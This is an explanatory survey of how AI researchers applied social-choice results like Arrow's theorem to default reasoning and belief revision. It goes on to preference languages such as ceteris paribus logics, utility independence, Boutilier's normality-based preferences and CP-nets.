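When all the criteria are total, a policy that satisfies the first three conditions has to use lexicographic priority. The top criterion decides every comparison except ties, the next one breaks those ties where it can, and so on, as in alphabetical order. Several default theories already worked roughly like this. For example, in John McCarthy's prioritized circumscription, a designer ranks the kinds of abnormality to be minimized.

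Doyle and Wellman find lexicographic rankings too rigid. Lower criteria can never overrule a higher one, even if they all oppose it, so no lexicographic rule can reproduce a majority vote of three criteria on two models. Doyle's 1991 paper *Rational Belief Revision* gives an extreme example. An agent has 1,001 beliefs of almost equal value and must give up either the most valuable one or the other thousand. A method that ranks each option by the most valuable belief it keeps will give up the thousand.

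Designers can always get a particular case right by adding a new criterion that overrides the others. Many did this with the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man called Fred. Loaded guns normally stay loaded and living people normally stay alive, but Fred can't survive a shot from a loaded gun. A rule about causes or about the order of events gives the expected answer, that Fred dies. Doyle and Wellman accept such patches as improvements but object to relying on them alone. The new criterion automatically overrides the old ones, so nobody examines any conflicts between them.

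Other researchers tried to make priorities easier to use. Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens, in *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* (2002), proved that once the ban on dictators is dropped, the lexicographic rule is the only way of combining preferences that satisfies conditions like the rest of Arrow's. Dropping the ban also gave them a complete algebra of priorities. Two operators, "but" and "on the other hand", can express any priority arrangement, and a set of equations determines when two arrangements are equivalent. The algebra helps a designer write and simplify a hierarchy, but the designer still has to know which criterion should come first.

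It might seem better to give each criterion authority over its own subject. Amartya Sen had shown that even this can contradict unanimity. Suppose a cardiologist has the final word on angina versus heart failure, and a lung specialist on asthma versus pneumonia:

- The cardiologist's ranking, from best to worst, is pneumonia, angina, heart failure, asthma.
- The lung specialist's ranking is heart failure, asthma, pneumonia, angina.

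Angina ranks above heart failure on the cardiologist's authority, and both doctors rank heart failure above asthma. Asthma ranks above pneumonia on the lung specialist's authority, and both doctors rank pneumonia above angina, so the combined ranking is circular. The two doctors' domains don't overlap, but the preferences they share link them.

### Ways around the theorem

Arrow's conditions allow only rankings, so one response is to add information about how strong each preference is. Strengths within a single criterion don't help alone. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, explains that independence restricts a policy to comparing two options at a time. If a criterion's scale has no fixed zero or unit, scores of 10 and 9 can be rescaled to 10 and 0, so two scores show only their order. Comparisons between criteria, without strengths within each, lead to almost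 dictatorial policies. With both kinds of information, a policy can add up weighted scores as multiattribute utility theory does. This solves the problem, but someone has to supply numbers for every model. Doyle and Wellman doubted that designers of default logics would agree to that, though they thought a program might learn useful numbers from experience.

A policy can also work well if it doesn't have to accept every set of criteria. Sen had shown that majority rule produces no circles if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks best, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks worst. The three physicians violate this condition because each diagnosis appears once in every position. Rules about a single question, such as the two about Nixon's pacifism, satisfy it because they all rank having no view last. Majority rule can then produce a tie but not a circle. The problem in Theorem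 2 arises because six rules about different propositions rank the same three states.

*Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) extended Sen's result to partial orders without ties. Majority rule still works if Sen's condition holds for every way of filling in the missing comparisons. It also works if the criteria rank so few options that the majority preferences never form a chain of three. These results suit agents whose criteria are similar or sparse, and a designer would have to check that the criteria stay that way as the agent gains new ones.

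Another option is to leave some pairs unranked. Weymark kept total individual orders but allowed the overall order to be partial. The proof of Arrow's theorem then fails at the step where the overall order has to compare flu with typhoid. A decisive group no longer has to shrink to one member, and Weymark proved that the result is an oligarchy. Its members prevail when they agree, but if two of them have opposite strict preferences, the pair stays unranked. If all individuals count equally, the oligarchy includes everyone, so any two individuals can leave a pair unranked in this way. Under a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the only possible rule ranks one option at least as high as another if and only if every individual does.

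Pini and colleagues allowed the individual orders to be partial too, and required the overall order to follow a unanimous preference only when it is strict. The unanimity rule, which follows unanimous preferences and leaves all other pairs unranked, has no dictator, but it makes everyone a "weak dictator", someone whose strict preferences the overall order never reverses. They proved that at least one weak dictator must exist if the best options in the overall order are all tied, or if the worst ones are. They also objected that conflict resolution is a very strong demand, since the unanimity rule fails it.

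Doyle and Wellman had defended the demand for conflict resolution with a version of Buridan's ass. A donkey must choose between hay close by and better-tasting apples further away, and it starves if it refuses to decide. The example shows that an agent sometimes has to act, but the donkey can act without an overall order that compares hay with apples. If both criteria rank starving last, the unanimity rule puts both meals above it, and the donkey can pick either one. A default logic also uses only the most preferred models, so its conclusions are the same whether two unbeaten models are tied or unranked. Giving up conflict resolution therefore seems to do the least harm when an agent can pick arbitrarily among the unbeaten options. It is less helpful when a doctor must choose between two treatments that could each be fatal if the diagnosis is wrong.

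Since the logic needs only the best models, a policy might also select those directly instead of ranking every model. Doyle and Wellman expected little from this, because Sen had pointed out that the usual impossibility proofs also apply to such choices. Pini and colleagues later proved a version for partial orders without ties. Their result covers selection rules that respect unanimous first choices and never drop a winner merely because someone comes to rank it higher. Under any such rule, with at least two agents and three options, there is an agent who always has at least one of its favourites among the winners. This is much weaker than dictatorship, since other options can also win.

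Independence may be easier to give up than Doyle and Wellman suggest. They defend it partly by analogy with default logics, in which a model that is best in some set should remain best in any smaller set that contains it. A points system can have this property without satisfying independence. Suppose each criterion gives a model one point for every possible model it beats, and the program counts the points once, before it learns anything. The totals give a fixed ranking, so removing models can't change the order of those that remain. Doyle and Wellman also argue that without independence, a criterion can have more influence if its stated ranking is false. This matters most when criteria come from rival experts who might exaggerate. A designer who writes all the rules has less reason to worry, although the effect of each rule becomes harder to predict.

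### From default rules to changing one's mind

Doyle extended the argument to belief revision, the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. The leading theory, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, gives eight axioms for removing a belief. An agent that follows them acts as if it had a total ranking of its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up. Doyle argued that agents in practice have several partial and conflicting reasons for keeping a belief, such as how recent it is and how reliable its source is.

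Doyle proposed that the agent instead choose the remaining set of beliefs that it most prefers. This choice is guaranteed to satisfy only three of the eight axioms: the result is a proper state of belief, contains nothing new, and no longer includes the unwanted belief. All eight hold if the agent always prefers believing more to believing less, but Doyle doubted that it always should. Winston Smith in *1984* is better off not knowing certain facts, because he will be tortured if he reveals that he knows them.

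Doyle applied the same five conditions and impossibility theorem to conflicts among an agent's reasons, and the problem with partial criteria arises there too. He also worked out what goes wrong when a policy breaks a condition. If the policy ignores unanimity or has a dictator, the agent can still choose consistently, but it neglects some of its reasons. If the policy violates independence, an irrelevant extra option can change which of two beliefs the agent keeps. If the policy's strict preferences run in a circle, no set of remaining beliefs is best, so under Doyle's definition the agent keeps all its beliefs, including the one it was supposed to give up.

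## Languages for stating what an agent should want

### Ranking one condition over another

Suppose a job seeker's goals are high pay and short hours. Other things equal, these goals determine which of two jobs is preferable unless one pays well but has long hours and the other pays badly but has short hours. In the logic that Doyle and colleagues published in 1991, the job seeker can also decide between those two jobs by ranking high pay "over" short hours.

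*p* is over *q*, written *p* ≥ *q*, when any outcome with *p* true and *q* false is at least as good as any outcome with *p* false and *q* true, provided the two outcomes agree on everything that has no bearing on *p* or *q*. Outcomes in which both or neither are true are not compared. A goal is the special case in which *q* is the negation of *p*.

Such statements obey contraposition. If *p* ranks over *q*, then not-*q* ranks over not-*p*, because both statements compare the same pairs of outcomes. For example, someone who ranks high pay over short hours must also rank long hours over low pay.

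Chaining preference statements is riskier. "A broken leg" counts as preferred to "a broken leg or a pay rise", because no outcome makes the first true and the second false, so nothing can violate the statement. "A broken leg or a pay rise" counts as preferred to "a pay rise" for a similar reason. If the relation were transitive, a broken leg would be preferred to a pay rise.

Chains do work when the first and last conditions are basic facts or their negations, and all three conditions concern separate matters. Suppose the job seeker ranks pay over hours and hours over a short commute. Two jobs have short hours, but the first is well paid with a long commute and the second is badly paid with a short commute. Both can be compared with a third job that is well paid with long hours and a short commute. The first job is at least as good as the third because hours rank over the commute, and the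 third is at least as good as the second because pay ranks over hours. Two jobs with long hours can be compared through a third job in a similar way, so pay ranks over the commute.

### Deciding what counts as equal

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had based a "logic of preference" on nearly the same definition in 1963, as Doyle and Wellman acknowledged in 1994. They thought von Wright had missed a difficulty that their own 1991 logic shared. Both logics derive the meaning of "everything else" from the wording of the conditions. The 1991 version holds fixed all the basic facts except those that determine whether *p* and *q* are true.

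A tenant might say they would rather live near the office than far from it. If the vocabulary includes commuting time as a separate basic fact, the two flats being compared must have the same commuting time. But no flat near the office has the same commute as a distant one, so there are no flats to compare. Dropping commuting time from the vocabulary would make the comparison possible, but the tenant may need it for other purposes.

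Doyle and Wellman's solution was to let the designer specify directly which outcomes are alike for a given comparison, which they called a contextual equivalence. For each set of conditions, it divides the outcomes into groups, and a preference statement compares only outcomes in the same group. The tenant's designer could put two flats in one group whenever they match in rent and size, even if their commutes differ.

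This freedom makes contextual equivalence more useful for stating preferences than for reasoning with them. Contraposition holds for any grouping, but many of the more useful inferences do not. For example, to recover the rule that two goals on separate matters combine into one, Doyle and Wellman again had to require groupings that behave like independent attributes.

### Building a utility function from parts

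A job seeker who ranks high pay above short hours can decide which job is better, but not how much risk of unemployment to accept to get it. That decision requires a utility function, and designers would rather not write one for all combinations of features at once. In their 1992 paper on modular utility, Wellman and Doyle asked when a designer can write separate functions for separate features and combine them later.

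The condition they needed was utility independence. Attribute *x* is utility independent of attribute *y* if the agent's preferences over gambles on *x* do not depend on the fixed value of *y*. Choose some value *y*₀ as a reference point. The functions u(*x*, *y*) and u(*x*, *y*₀) then rank all gambles on *x* in the same way. Two utility functions that do this can differ only in their zero point and unit, so

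u(*x*, *y*) = *a* · u(*x*, *y*₀) + *b*, with *a* > 0.

The numbers *a* and *b* may change with *y*, so they are really functions of *y*. Calling them g and h, and writing u₁(*x*) for u(*x*, *y*₀), gives

u(*x*, *y*) = g(*y*) · u₁(*x*) + h(*y*).

Engel and Wellman (2008), in *CUI Networks*, discuss a small example from Bacchus and Grove's *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (1995):

| | Healthy | Sick |
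|---|---|---|
| Rich | 5 | 1 |
| Not rich | 2 | 0 |

Let *x* be wealth and *y* be health, with sickness as the reference point. Then u₁ is 1 for being rich and 0 otherwise. For a sick person g is 1 and h is 0, while for a healthy person g is 3 and h is 2. Wealth adds three times as much utility in health as in sickness, so no sum of a wealth score and a health score can reproduce the table. Wealth is still utility independent of health, because it has only two values and more of it is always better.

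When an attribute has three possible values, an agent can always prefer more of it and still lack utility independence. In another of Engel and Wellman's examples, being fit, in good health or sick has utilities of 12, 8 and 5 for a rich person in the city, and 3, 2 and 1 for a poor one. The rich person prefers an even gamble between fitness and sickness, with an expected utility of 8.5, to good health for certain. The poor person is indifferent between them. A single utility function for health therefore cannot represent both people's preferences.

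Wellman and Doyle concluded that anyone who writes a separate utility function for a feature has assumed utility independence, knowingly or not. They acknowledged that a designer might reasonably make this assumption even where it is false, if the reduction in computation outweighs the errors.

The more independent the attributes are, the fewer numbers the designer has to specify. If each attribute is utility independent of the rest, utility has a *multilinear* form, with a weight, called a scaling constant, for each group of attributes that might interact. In the table above, wealth has weight 1, health has weight 2, and having both adds a bonus of 2. This form needs on the order of 2ⁿ constants for *n* attributes. If every group of attributes is also utility independent of the remaining ones, a *multiplicative* form is enough, with only on the order of *n* constants. For ten attributes,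 that means roughly ten constants instead of a thousand.

Most problems fall somewhere between the two. Wellman and Doyle's example is a planner that compares ways of moving military cargo. Its designer has utility functions for these five things:

- the amount of bulk cargo moved
- safety
- money and lateness together
- money, vehicles, facilities and crews together
- vehicles and facilities together

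The third and fourth functions both involve money. By a theorem that the economist W. M. Gorman published in 1968, if two overlapping groups of attributes are each utility independent of everything else, so are the parts they share and the parts they don't. Money, lateness and the block of three resources are therefore each utility independent too. The planner can work out the following "utility tree" from the five functions:

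- Overall utility (multilinear)
  - Bulk cargo
  - Safety
  - Costs and delay (multiplicative)
    - Money
    - Lateness
    - Resources (multilinear)
      - Vehicles and facilities
      - Crews

Vehicles and facilities stay together because the designer supplied only a joint function for them. Crews have no utility function of their own, since the value of using fewer people may depend on the vehicles and facilities in use. The method can also expose a contradiction. If the function for money and lateness does not split into two, it is incompatible with the function for money and resources.

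Wellman and Doyle made up the independence relations in this example, so it shows how the method works but not how often real preferences have such relations. Engel and Wellman later relaxed the requirement so that independence need hold only when certain other attributes are fixed. For a fit person in their example, being rich, middling or poor is worth 12, 6 and 3 in the city, and 10, 6 and 4 in the country. Multiplying the city values by ⅔ and adding 2 gives the country values, so the person ranks gambles on wealth the same way in both places, despite preferring the city when rich and the country when poor.

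### Turning statements into numbers

Utility functions suit programs, but people find it easier to make statements such as "high pay over short hours". McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, gave a method for converting such statements into a utility function. Their program draws a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow from one outcome to another whenever a statement ranks the first strictly above the second. If the arrows form a cycle, the statements are inconsistent. Otherwise, an outcome's utility can be the number of arrows on the longest path that starts from it.

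Suppose a designer states that *p* is a goal, that *q* is a goal, and that *p* is over *q*, all as strict preferences. The longest path from "both" runs through "*p* alone" and "*q* alone" to "neither". A weighted sum with 2 points for *p* and 1 for *q* gives the same utilities, but reversing the weights breaks the third statement:

| Outcome | Longest path | *p* = 2, *q* = 1 | *p* = 1, *q* = 2 |
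|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *p* alone | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *q* alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weights of 3 and 2 would also satisfy all three statements, and so would 20 and 1, but agents with these two sets of weights can choose differently when there is risk. Offered either *q* for certain or an even chance of *p* and otherwise nothing, the first agent takes *q* (2 against 1.5) and the second gambles (10 against 1). The designer's statements do not favour either choice, so the outcome depends on which weights the program picks.

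Similarly, the utility of an outcome that no statement covers depends on the method used to read utilities off the graph. McGeachie and Doyle offer four methods. In their worked example, one gives such an outcome the lowest utility, and another ties it with the best. Both results are consistent with everything the designer stated.

The method can also be slow, because *n* yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ outcomes and a few statements can link them all. McGeachie and Doyle show four statements that rank all 16 combinations of four features in a single order, like the binary numbers from 15 down to 0. Each additional feature, with one more statement, doubles the length of the ranking. The method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case, though the task itself may be easier. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 produce the same ranking of 16 without any graph, and McGeachie and Doyle left open how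 hard the problem is.

They described a faster method in *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002). The program starts by treating every feature as independent. If two statements give opposite preferences for one feature depending on the value of another, it groups those features. It then builds a small graph for each group and looks for weights under which, for every statement, the groups that agree with it outweigh those that disagree. In the example above, *p* only needs a larger weight than *q*.

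However, the test for independence uses only preferences between definite outcomes, and the final utility is a weighted sum. Such a sum can rank the four combinations of health and wealth correctly, but it cannot represent wealth as worth more to a healthy person than to a sick one. An agent that uses it may therefore misjudge gambles.

### All else equal or all else normal

Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, doubted that people usually mean "all else being equal". Wellman and Doyle's definition requires that achieving a goal be an improvement whatever the other circumstances are, as long as they stay fixed. In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994), he called this requirement "a very strong, and probably rarely applicable, condition" and proposed "all else being normal" instead.

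Boutilier's logic ranks outcomes separately by how good they are and by how normal they are. "Ideally B, given A" means that B is true in the best outcomes in which A is true. The agent works out what is normally true given what it knows, then looks for the best outcomes consistent with that. If it sees clouds, and clouds usually bring rain, it takes an umbrella, even though the best cloudy day is a dry one without an umbrella.

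Exceptions are easy to express in this logic. A commuter can ideally want no umbrella, ideally want one in the rain, and ideally want none when driving in the rain. But the last two statements imply that the commuter would ideally walk when it rains, which few people who said these things would accept. Boutilier's explanation is that the commuter probably expects not to have the car but doesn't say so. A program that takes the statements literally will wrongly conclude that the commuter would prefer to walk.

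Doyle and Wellman had responded to an earlier version of the proposal. They thought that Boutilier's reading captured more directly how preferences can have exceptions, while theirs could express preferences that hold in all circumstances, not just likely ones. The difference matters when, for example, a robot should deliver parts A and B but part B is missing. If delivering A is a goal in Wellman and Doyle's sense, it is still worth doing. Under the method Boutilier used to fill in unstated preferences, the robot becomes indifferent about delivering A because the best outcomes are no longer possible. Boutilier acknowledged this problem and pointed to refinements that count how many preferences an outcome violates.

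That method assumes that every outcome is as good as the stated preferences allow. Boutilier defends the assumption with the example of a robot that has to paint a blemished part. To paint it, the robot must move some equipment to one of three places, none of which the user has mentioned. If all three are acceptable, the robot can pick one and proceed. But by the same reasoning, spilling paint on the floor is acceptable if the user forgot to rule it out.

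In *Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl assumed instead that unmentioned outcomes are neutral. They also attached a strength to each conditional desire and let more specific desires override general ones. Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal does neither. Boutilier objected that neutrality makes the robot avoid options for no reason, and that Tan and Pearl's conditional desires have implications for cases where the condition is false. In their system, someone who prefers coffee when the choice is coffee or tea must also dislike having neither. Boutilier's own conditional preferences have no such implications.

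### Conditional preferences as a graph

Boutilier later returned to preferences that hold "all else being equal", but let them depend on conditions. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1999), in *Reasoning with Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, represent such preferences as a graph, now known as a CP-net. Each feature is a point in the graph, and arrows lead to it from the features that affect the agent's preference about it. A table at each point ranks the feature's values for every combination of values of those other features.

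Wellman and Doyle had trouble with the raincoat example, but it needs only two points and one arrow, from rain to coat. The table for rain ranks being out of the rain above being in it. The table for the coat ranks wearing it above leaving it off in the rain, and the reverse otherwise. To compare two outcomes, the program looks for a series of single changes that leads from one to the other, each an improvement according to the table for whatever changed. Someone standing in the rain without a coat can put one on, then go indoors, then take it off, and each step is an improvement. These steps pass through all four combinations, so the two tables determine the whole ranking.

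A CP-net cannot rank the job seeker's two middling jobs, though. One pays more and the other has shorter hours, so any series of single changes from one to the other improves one feature and worsens the other. The graph cannot express "high pay over short hours". Engel and Wellman make the related objection that CP-nets may be too limited for decisions where the right tradeoff depends on amounts of money or time.

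Comparing outcomes can also be hard even when the graph determines the answer. Boutilier and colleagues found their search methods quite effective when the graph is a chain, a tree, or a somewhat looser structure called a polytree. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) that for CP-nets in general, where arrows may form cycles, comparing outcomes and checking whether the preferences are consistent are both PSPACE-complete. This means they are as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponential time.

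The proof translates STRIPS planning problems into CP-nets. Improving an outcome one feature at a time resembles carrying out a plan one action at a time, so deciding which of two outcomes is better can be as hard as finding a plan. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) and *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) both cite CP-nets.

### When the stated goal is wrong

All these languages start from what somebody says they want. Doyle later used the example of a man who tells a financial planner, "I want to retire at age 60." The planner works out some ways to do it, but the man dislikes them all. Asked why he chose 60, he finds he has no good reason but has strong reasons for keeping his salary and benefits. The planner mentions that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied. The man puts the question off for at least five years and decides to get more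 out of his work.

A classical planner would have taken the opening remark as its goal and planned for him to stop working by 60. Read as a ceteris paribus preference, the remark could be true, since he might well choose retirement if his income stayed the same. It would still be a poor guide to action, because retiring ends his salary. Boutilier's reading works better here because it takes into account that losing the salary is a normal consequence of retiring. On that reading, the man was mistaken about what he wanted.

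The conversation would still have been necessary, whichever reading was chosen. The man had to see what his goal involved before he could tell that he didn't want it, and the planner had to be willing to question it. Doyle complained that neither expected utility theory nor the planning programs of the time had a satisfactory account of how a rational person revises a goal in this way.
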